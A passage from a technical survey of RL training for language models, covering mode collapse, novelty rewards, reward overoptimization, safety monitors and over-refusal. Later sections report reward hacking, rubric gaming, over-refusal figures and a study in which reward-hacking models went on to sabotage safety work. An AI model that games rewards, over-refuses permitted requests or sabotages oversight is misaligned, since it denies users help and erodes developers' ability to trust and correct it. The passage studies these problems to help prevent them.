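The formula follows from rewriting the objective as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats penalized training as an attempt to match a target distribution defined by the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$.

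Only the ratio $r/\beta$ appears in the formula, so the overall scale of the reward weights relative to $\beta$ determines how far the model moves from the reference. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$, except under the original GRPO. The penalty treats all departures alike, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones.

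Developers usually choose a small $\beta$. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training with checkable rewards and uses 1 as a strong stress test. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the best policy at a $\beta$ of 0.04 has odds of answering correctly that are $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times the reference model's. That policy almost always answers correctly if the reference model has any real chance of doing so. In practice, the penalty mostly slows the trained policy's movement toward this optimum.

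### How training loses variety

The formula also gives the ratio between any two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

If two correct responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, so the best policy would keep both. In practice, training tends to favour the more common one, because the policy learns only from responses it samples. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a method with a small early lead appears in more samples, receives more reinforcement and so appears more often still. As another method becomes rare, the expected size of its updates shrinks toward zero, which makes its decline hard to reverse.

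The table shows an idealized policy with one parameter per response, trained in small steps on correctness alone with no KL penalty. At the start, the policy uses a common correct method 30% of the time and a rare correct method 10% of the time.

| | Start | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 60% | 11% | 3% |
| Common correct method | 30% | 79% | 91% |
| Rare correct method | 10% | 10% | 6% |
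| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Chance that two correct responses use different methods | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 97%, while the rare method ends up less likely than at the start. Entropy, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability and is zero when the policy always gives the same response. For language models, developers usually calculate it token by token, which takes little compute. But falling entropy can be harmless, since a policy that stops making mistakes also has lower entropy.

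Another common check is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and its tries are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. For a single problem, pass@k rises whenever $p$ rises. But its average over several problems can fall while average pass@1, the ordinary success rate, improves. Suppose a policy solves one problem 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25% and average pass@16 is 91%. If training changes the success rates to 90% and 0%, average pass@1 rises to 45% but average pass@16 falls to 50%, because the policy no longer solves the harder problem even occasionally.

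Pass@k cannot detect lost variety among the correct answers to one problem. In the table above, pass@16 stays at nearly 100%, so d'Aliberti and colleagues measure the chance that two correct responses differ, shown in the last row. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and its checker identifies which solution a response reached. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with each of three algorithms on each kind of problem, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22.

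Leading models also gave little variety in their answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured the graph correctly in all 1,024 of its responses to 128 problems, but its eight responses to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Developers do not publish how they train such models, so this result cannot establish that reinforcement learning was the cause.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute more of the loss of variety to the objective. With a small $\beta$, even tiny differences in reward leave the best policy with almost no variety. A reward gap of 0.1 between two good responses multiplies the odds of the better one by about 12 when $\beta$ is 0.04, and by more than $10^{43}$ when it is 0.001. When the rewards are exactly equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's bias, so a method that was ten times rarer than another stays ten times rarer. This account is compatible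 with the feedback loop, since sampling makes rare methods rarer and the objective does nothing to make them more common.

### Whether the KL penalty helps

A KL penalty contains a reward for variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the divergence into two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

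The entropy term $H(\pi)$ in the penalty favours varied responses, and the other term favours responses to which the reference model already assigns high probability. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can produce. That guarantee is weak in practice, since a probability of one in a billion satisfies it.

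Experimental results are mixed on how much the penalty matters. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed when the developers removed the penalty from reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), removing it had little effect on the final score. The developers called it "not a critical regularizer" but kept it for stability in larger runs. The Olmo 3 developers dropped it without trouble. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that other researchers want to drop it altogether because they consider it too conservative for long reasoning.

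In several other studies, the penalty delayed collapse without preventing it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, and a $\beta$ of 0.005 slowed entropy loss in a 7-billion-parameter model. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a $\beta$ of 0.04 delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than varying the prompts. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training under five recipes, one of which included a KL penalty. They prove that the optimal policy concentrates on a single strategy when the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to $\beta$. This result follows the same logic as the ratio formula.

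*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. The penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves useful variety when that model is capable, but holds back learning when it is weak. This explanation fits the theory, but the large runs differ in too many other ways to test it. In *Ring-Zero*, for instance, the software that generated responses and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities, and this mismatch grew without limit when there was no penalty.

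Researchers also disagree about whether a different divergence would help. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that the standard reverse KL pushes a policy toward a single solution, and proposes replacing it. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than the choice of divergence, and that both reverse KL and forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, can define a target with little variety. Huang and colleagues also saw collapse with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

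### Combining a majority vote with a novelty score

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines a stability signal and a novelty signal in one reward. Its method, EVOL-RL, is for problems without reference answers. The policy generates 64 responses to a problem, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. The program then randomly selects 32 of the responses for the update.

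To score novelty, a separate model converts the reasoning in each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Let $\bar{s}_i$ be the average similarity of response $i$ to the others in its group, where one group agrees with the majority and the other does not. Let $m_i$ be its highest similarity to any other response. Its novelty is

$$u_i = 1 - (0.5\,\bar{s}_i + 0.5\,m_i).$$

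The program rescales these scores within each group so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. The rescaled score $\tilde{u}_i$ determines where the reward falls within a fixed band.

| Response | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the majority | $0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i$ | 0.5 to 1 |
| Disagrees with the majority | $-1 + 0.5\,\tilde{u}_i$ | −1 to −0.5 |
| Has no valid numerical answer | −1 | −1 |

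Because the bands do not overlap, novelty can never make up for disagreeing with the majority. The rule resembles the lexicographic one described earlier, in that novelty only affects the ranking of responses tied on agreement.

Suppose five responses all agree and have novelty scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.90, −0.90, −0.37, +0.42 and +1.75, so the update makes three responses less likely even though all five give the majority answer. A reward for agreement alone would have produced no update. The rescaling can also amplify meaningless differences, because the most novel response would get a reward of 1 even if the five scores differed by only a thousandth.

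EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus to discourage the policy from concentrating its token probabilities, and looser clipping on the upper side to let rare, well-rewarded responses gain probability faster. It keeps a very small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$).

Zhou and colleagues compared it with TTRL, an earlier method that rewards only agreement with the majority. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025 (AIME25), which was not in the training data. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@16, in percent.

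| | Trained on AIME24 | Trained on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 / 30.0 | 5.5 / 30.0 |
| Majority only (TTRL) | 4.6 / 18.5 | 7.2 / 29.9 |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1 / 42.0 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| EVOL-RL without the novelty score | 15.9 / 37.4 | 11.1 / 34.8 |
| EVOL-RL without the entropy bonus | 6.6 / 27.8 | 14.7 / 34.3 |
| EVOL-RL without the looser clipping | 8.1 / 31.1 | 11.4 / 31.3 |
| EVOL-RL without the bonus or the looser clipping | 9.2 / 32.2 | 12.5 / 37.4 |

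The majority-only model scored 16.7% (5 of 30 questions) on both pass@1 and pass@16 on the AIME24 problems it was trained on. Sixteen tries were no better than one, which suggests that the model gave essentially the same answer to each problem every time.

Most of the AIME24 gain over TTRL came from parts of the method other than the novelty score, since the model still reached 15.9% and 37.4% without it. The novelty score mattered more when the training problems came from the easier MATH-500 set. In the AIME24 column, removing both the entropy bonus and the looser clipping did less harm than removing either one alone. The two may interact, or results may vary by several points from run to run.

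Across two model sizes, three training sets and five tests, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. On a 35-billion-parameter model that was much stronger at the start, it led on AIME25 by 2.9 points on pass@1 and 3.5 on pass@16, though that run lasted only 30 updates. The same three components also helped when a checker supplied the right answers, raising pass@16 on two AIME tests by 7% to 12%.

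Zhou and colleagues then varied how much novelty could add to the reward. These models trained on MATH-500.

| Maximum added for novelty | MATH-500 pass@1 | AIME25 pass@1 | AIME25 pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3 | 11.1 | 34.8 |
| 0.5 (default) | 79.8 | 16.1 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 77.4 | 16.8 | 36.1 |
| 1.5 | 59.6 | 7.0 | 31.2 |
| 2.0 | 36.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 |

At a novelty weight of 1.5, the reward bands for majority responses and other responses meet. At 2.0, a highly novel response that disagrees with the majority earns 1, while a near-copy of the majority solution earns 0.5. Accuracy collapsed at this weight, and pass@16 fell well below its value with no novelty reward. A moderate novelty reward improved both measures, but losses began before novelty could outweigh agreement. At 1.0, every majority response still earns more than any other response, yet pass@1 on MATH-500 and pass@16 on AIME25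 were lower than at 0.5.

### When the majority is wrong

A vote amplifies whichever answer is already most common. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, with the rest scattered. A vote among 64 responses picks that wrong answer about nine times in ten. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the vote would nearly always be right.

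When the majority vote is wrong, EVOL-RL gives each response with the majority's answer a reward of at least 0.5 and each correct response at most −0.5. The update therefore still pushes the policy away from the correct answer, though less strongly when the reasoning behind it is unusual. The hope is that the policy keeps producing correct responses long enough for training on other problems to make them more common.

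To test this, Zhou and colleagues measured how often at least one other response was right when the majority was wrong. Over 180 updates on MATH-500, that share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% with TTRL and stayed at about 50% with EVOL-RL. The majority vote's accuracy on AIME25 levelled off early under TTRL but kept rising under EVOL-RL. They acknowledge that keeping correct alternatives available does not guarantee that one will ever become the majority answer.

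### Measuring novelty

Each way of measuring novelty leaves room for empty variation, meaning responses that score as different without offering anything new.

| Measure | What it rewards | Empty variation that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Less predictable wording | The same solution in other words |
| Embedding distance | Reasoning text unlike other responses | Paraphrases, odd notation, digressions |
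| Strategies grouped by a judge model | A method the judge considers distinct | An old method with a new label or a needless detour |
| Rarity among correct solutions | A valid solution that few responses reach | A valid but useless alternative |

Zhou and colleagues tested embedding distance by having a language model reword 300 solutions without changing the reasoning. The average similarity between a reworded solution and its original was 0.834 (identical texts score 1), compared with 0.681 between separate solutions to the same problem. Rewording therefore produced about half the distance found between separate solutions (0.166 versus 0.319), so a policy could earn some novelty credit by changing only the wording, although Zhou and colleagues take the results as evidence that rewording barely moves a solution.

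In another test, a judge model compared pairs of solutions whose embeddings were either very similar or very different. Its judgments matched the embeddings on 83.9% of pairs. The test left out pairs of middling similarity, which would probably be harder.

*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses a judge during training itself to sort responses by overall strategy, and gives larger updates to correct responses with a rare strategy. This comes closer to what most people mean by a new approach, but, as d'Aliberti and colleagues point out, it adds a model call for every response and depends on the judge being right. The bonus also needs a correctness check, because if a problem has one right answer, rewarding rarity alone would mostly reinforce unusual mistakes.

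ModeBench avoids both problems by having a program identify each solution. However, this works only where a program can define what makes two solutions different, and the number of solutions doesn't measure their value. Some of ModeBench's Python problems accept several hundred different outputs, many of which a user might not care about.

### Preserving variety without a novelty reward

The broadest comparison from 2026 favours storing rare solutions over rewarding novelty. Re:Max, the method from d'Aliberti and colleagues, leaves the reward unchanged and stores one example the first time the policy finds a new correct solution to a training problem. Later updates raise the probability of every stored example with equal weight, however often the policy found that solution.

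On the smallest model trained, with 0.5 billion parameters, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to training without replay and nearly doubled the effective number of different correct solutions. Replay also improved accuracy and variety on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Several methods that alter the training signal to encourage variety did well on a single kind of problem but not across all five. Replay uses no more sampled responses than ordinary training, though it adds updates on the stored ones.

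The same study compared replay with a KL penalty at several strengths. On average, a penalty strong enough to match replay's variety reduced accuracy. The penalty did better on Python and on a recipe-planning task, where the starting model's outputs were already varied. A penalty can preserve only the variety already in the reference model, while replay is limited to what sampling finds.

Two other approaches change the rewards or the prompts. GX-Chen and colleagues give good responses that the reference model rarely produces just enough extra reward to equalize the final probabilities of good responses. By the ratio formula, a response that is a third as likely as another under the reference model needs a bonus of $\beta \log 3$, which is only 0.044 when $\beta$ is 0.04. Huang and colleagues use a language model to propose several solution methods for each training problem. They then train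 on responses to each method and add a term that stops any one method from outpacing the rest. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over strong baselines on mathematics, science and coding tests.

For stage 3 of the worked plan, replay would suit only some of the data. A program can tell two valid graph colourings apart, but the plan's mathematics checker checks only the final answer, so storing different methods for the same answer would require a judge or an embedding model, each of which has weaknesses.

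## Trading alignment against capability and novelty

In stage 4 of the worked plan, half the reward weight goes to safe behaviour. The developer can't measure safe behaviour directly, so they need a proxy, usually a learned preference model, a written rubric that another model applies, or a rule that a program checks. Training raises the proxy's score, including any part that comes from the proxy's mistakes.

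### What an alignment term measures

To fit a preference model to comparisons, developers usually assume that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the responses' scores. A lead of one point gives a probability of 73%, so annotators often pick the worse response. When Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, simulated annotators this way, about a third of 300,000 labels went the wrong way. A model fitted to such labels is least reliable on responses unlike those in its data, and training can push the policy toward exactly those responses.

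*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example of a harmless error, in which a proxy scores every response too high by the same amount. The proxy still ranks responses correctly, so optimizing against it cannot systematically lower quality. Errors are harmful when they favour a particular kind of response.

A rubric lists criteria for each prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. People can read a rubric and dispute its criteria, which they cannot do with a preference model. But many criteria are generic and recur across prompts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by opening each answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. The judge also makes mistakes. Late in one of the paper's medical training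 runs, it accepted about 40% of the criteria that a stronger judge rejected.

A rule check is consistent but covers only what its programmer foresaw. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, train agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. A rule that inspects only the final state misses dangerous actions that the agent later reverses, so their program looks for violations after every step. They also test the program that scores each task with near misses, such as a spreadsheet with the right formula in the wrong number format, and discard the task if a near miss still gets full marks after repairs.

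### Overoptimization

If training against a flawed proxy continues for long enough, the measured reward can keep rising while true quality peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) described it with a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, smaller proxies learned from its preferences, and the researchers optimized against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

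$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy alone, samples $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, its gain peaks at 1 when the divergence is 4, which takes about 150 samples, and is back to zero at a divergence of 16. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, the measure of quality in that study was itself synthetic.

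A hypothetical example shows why the peak occurs. A policy can give an ordinary response, a good one, or one that exploits a loophole in the proxy. The proxy scores the first two at their true values, 0 and 1, but it scores the exploit 1.5 when its true value is 0. The table uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

| | Ordinary | Good | Loophole | Measured reward | True quality |
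|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 76.7% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 54.5% | 44.3% | 1.2% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 5.2% | 84.4% | 10.4% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | under 0.1% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 1.30 | 0.40 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.50 | under 0.01 |

The loophole starts out so rare that moderate optimization mostly produces good responses. With a weaker penalty, the loophole's higher score eventually outweighs its rarity.

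Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. A divergence of $K$ lets the policy pick the best of about $e^K$ responses, while the comparisons can identify the best of only about $pM$. The limit on divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. A lower limit forgoes some of the gain, and a higher one risks overoptimization.

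Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest proxy, the best true reward grew with the number of comparisons $M$ roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ of 0.992), although $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990) and a linear fit was poor (0.571). Both logarithmic curves have steeply diminishing returns. For example, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy, so the result may not transfer exactly to reinforcement learning.

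Yang and colleagues trained policies using rubrics in medicine and science. Every 20 updates, they tested the policy on separate benchmarks, scored by both the inexpensive judge used in training and a stronger judge from another company. On the medical test, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not make the scores move in opposite directions, but a bias that grew as the policy changed could.

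Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of each rubric at every update so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores in percent.

| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, updates 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

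The stronger judge gave these scores. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, and saving the checkpoint at the peak would have given a better result than either late average. If several criteria repeat one requirement, dropping them independently often leaves a copy in place. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did worse than ordinary training.

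Quality can fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward had almost no correlation with accuracy. Over the whole run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only four. Its responses also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test of 84 examples, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between updates 15 and 45, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Developers often log divergence per token, so the figure for whole responses may have been much larger, but a limit based on the logged value would not have caught the decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists immediate decline as one of several patterns that quality can follow, along with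 steady improvement.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Whether alignment must cost capability

A policy that has not reached the Pareto front can improve on both alignment and capability, so whether improving one reduces the other depends partly on how much easy improvement remains. It also depends on how the developer supplies the alignment signal.

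The most favourable evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote synthetic conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness, in twelve domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, one on ordinary reinforcement learning data alone and the other on 95% ordinary data and 5% trait data.

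The trait model did better than the other model on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations separate from the training data. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. It matched or beat the other model on capability tests.

| Test | Ordinary data only | With 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.5 | 76.2 |
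| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 |

Only the gains on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are clearly larger than chance. The comparison involves only one model of each kind, which is too little to conclude that trait data improves software engineering, but I see no sign that it reduces capability.

Three further runs tested possible explanations for the gains. A model trained on the same conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness, showed no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, so the gains came from the reward and not just the topics. A model whose 5% of trait data covered only health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0. A model whose trait data excluded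 health and science still improved on health evaluations.

Trait conversations and ordinary tasks use different prompts and rewards, so this design avoids one conflict in a weighted sum, where a response can lose correctness points to earn alignment points. The two kinds of training can still interfere with each other through shared parameters. The 5% is a share of the data, not a weight, so the results can't be used to predict the effect of doubling the weight on an alignment term.

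The average improvement was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used real production traffic. The trait model also refused more often, and some of the alignment tests call for refusal. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, but the two models were almost level on tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning. This suggests that refusals explain much of any improvement on those tests.

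The trait model was also harder to steer toward harmful behavior. A prompt that told the model to give bad medical guidance cut the ordinary model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful guidance helped both models about equally. The trait model also degraded less after further training on harmful medical advice, but that test compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the trait data may not be the cause.

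### Safety before capability training

Kang, Yin and colleagues tested whether safe behaviour survives a later training stage that rewards only capability. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B with SFT on 2,199 demonstrations of ordinary computer tasks, 460 demonstrations of finishing a task safely despite a hazard such as a fake website, and 81 refusals. They then trained it with GRPO on 961 ordinary tasks, rewarding only task completion.

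| | OSWorld tasks completed | OS-BLIND attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| After joint SFT | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on capability | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The second stage raised task completion by 4.5 points and lost 2 of the 61 points of attack avoidance that SFT had added. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning used a very low learning rate, and a longer or more aggressive stage might have lost more. OS-BLIND also counts an attack as avoided whether the agent refuses or simply fails, so the 64.3% avoidance rate is not the share of tasks the agent finished safely.

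The mix of demonstrations mattered more than the later training. The next table compares models after the same number of SFT updates.

| Demonstrations used | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Capability and safe continuation | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Capability and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Capability and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

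Capability training alone barely improved safety. Adding 81 refusals to the first two kinds of data raised attack avoidance from 13.0% to 66.3% but lowered task completion by 3.5 points. Replacing the demonstrations of safe continuation with more refusals lowered task completion by another 6.5 points and gave almost no extra protection. For this agent, choosing which safe behaviour to teach was therefore more useful than adding more refusals.

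### Stopping harm without stopping work

A developer can also place the safety decision in a separate monitor. *STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to read an agent's history and its next proposed action, then let the action proceed, ask for clarification or stop it. The trade-off between missing harm and interrupting safe work is easy to measure here.

The reward for each action depends on timing. Before any risk is visible, continuing earns 1 and any intervention earns −1. Once a risk appears, asking earns 1, stopping 0.5 and continuing −1. At the last step where intervention could still prevent the harm, only stopping earns a positive reward. Most steps in the data are harmless and would dominate the updates under an ordinary average, so the training program gives half the total weight to steps that call for intervention and half to the rest.

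| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 33.3% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 35.4% | 81.8% |
| After SFT and timing-based reinforcement learning | 27.2% | 79.1% |
| StepSafe-4B, which adds feedback on reasoning | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
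| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two older monitors, let little harm through because they interrupt most safe runs. SFT made the small Qwen model interrupt less often but miss slightly more harm. The timing-based reward improved both measures relative to the untrained model, and StepSafe-4B also beats StepGuard, the strongest earlier open monitor, on both. The trade-off returns in the 8-billion-parameter version, which misses less harm but interrupts more often. Claude Sonnet 5, a general commercial model that Gu and colleagues gave the same instructions, misses about as much harm as StepSafe-8B but interrupts far less safe work.

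An experiment without SFT separates the effect of the reward method from that of the earlier training. Scoring each run as a whole with GRPO modestly improved both measures, lowering missed harm to 31.5% and raising the share of safe runs left uninterrupted to 73.4%. Comparing decisions made at the same point in a run cut missed harm further, to 26.4%, but left only 70.1% of safe runs uninterrupted. Two other ways of assigning credit to individual steps reduced interruptions but missed more harm than the untrained model. So with the same base model and task, the training method determines whether the two aims conflict.

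### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on an alignment term that only scores responses to unsafe requests. The resulting refusals of harmless requests, called over-refusal, can outnumber the additional unsafe requests blocked, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of requests to the assistant in the worked plan are unsafe. Out of 10,000 requests, raising the refusal rate for unsafe ones from 65% to 90% blocks 25 more. If the refusal rate for harmless ones also rises from 3% to 5%, the model refuses 198 more harmless requests.

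An increase in refusals can be hard to see in an alignment score. OpenAI's trait model refused 2.7% of everyday chat conversations, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. In an evaluation of emotional reliance, refusals rose from 7% to 40% while the alignment score rose from 82.5 to 100. Some of those refusals may be right, but a developer could not tell which from the score alone.

Gu and colleagues show one way to target the term more precisely. When they gave their monitor detailed explanations of violations only, the share of safe runs it didn't flag fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. They then collected the monitor's false alarms and had it write rules for when each kind of apparent violation is harmless. They kept a rule only if it cleared at least half of a sample of false alarms and none of the matched real violations. With these rules, the share rose to 80.0%. They also paired safe and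 unsafe runs of the same task. The untrained model flagged both runs in 55% of the pairs, while StepSafe flagged both in 16.5%. Paired tests like this show whether a model is reacting to an alarming topic instead of the agent's actions.

This is a reason to include harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones in the training prompts for stage 4 of the worked plan, and to reward useful answers to them. The plan's 5% limit on refused harmless requests would detect over-refusal, but it wouldn't teach the model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

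### The same search finds solutions and loopholes

An unusual response might be a better solution or a reward hack, and reinforcement learning favours both equally if they score the same. Jagadeesh and colleagues make this point, arguing that the same exploration lets models discover both new strategies and loopholes.

A novelty term makes unusual responses more likely, whether or not they exploit a loophole. In the loophole example, the policy at $\beta = 0.2$ uses the loophole 10% of the time. If a novelty term rewarded the loophole 0.3 more than the other responses because it is rare, that rate would rise to 34% and true quality would fall from 0.84 to 0.62. Requiring correctness first, as EVOL-RL does with its majority vote, protects only against loopholes that the correctness check detects.

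Yet a policy that has found a reward hack often produces less varied responses. In the runs that Yang and colleagues trained on full rubrics, responses collapsed late in training into similar, template-like answers, while rubric dropout preserved more variety. Falling variety can therefore be a sign of reward hacking. A novelty term might make a policy less likely to settle on one template, but it is unclear whether it would do this more often than it would lead the policy to new loopholes.

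The stability term has a similar double effect, since a strong penalty preserves both a reference model's honesty and its habit of flattering users. The developer has to rely on the alignment term to distinguish between the two. In the example, the stability term suppresses the loophole only because the reference model rarely uses it. If the reference model gave the loophole 9.9% of the time and the good response 0.1%, the loophole would remain more likely than the good response at every value of $\beta$. This follows from the formula, but no experiment described here measured it directly.

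### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking can also change behaviour far from the task where it began. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about reward hacks through further pretraining, then applied reinforcement learning in environments that could be hacked. The models learned to exploit the rewards and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

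Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". One proposed explanation is that training on a narrow behaviour changes the persona the model adopts, so a model rewarded for cheating acts like a cheat in general. OpenAI's health-only result fits this explanation in the opposite direction. The shared timing in the Anthropic study is suggestive, but the models had been given knowledge of reward hacks beforehand, so the study does not establish how often ordinary training has this effect.

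The Anthropic team also found a partial remedy related to inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour. A model trained this way is less likely to misbehave without that instruction, perhaps because it has learned to follow a request rather than to cheat.

A loophole in a coding reward can therefore damage alignment even when the alignment term and its weight are sound. A developer may do more good by fixing the coding reward than by raising the alignment weight to compensate.

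### Raising each weight

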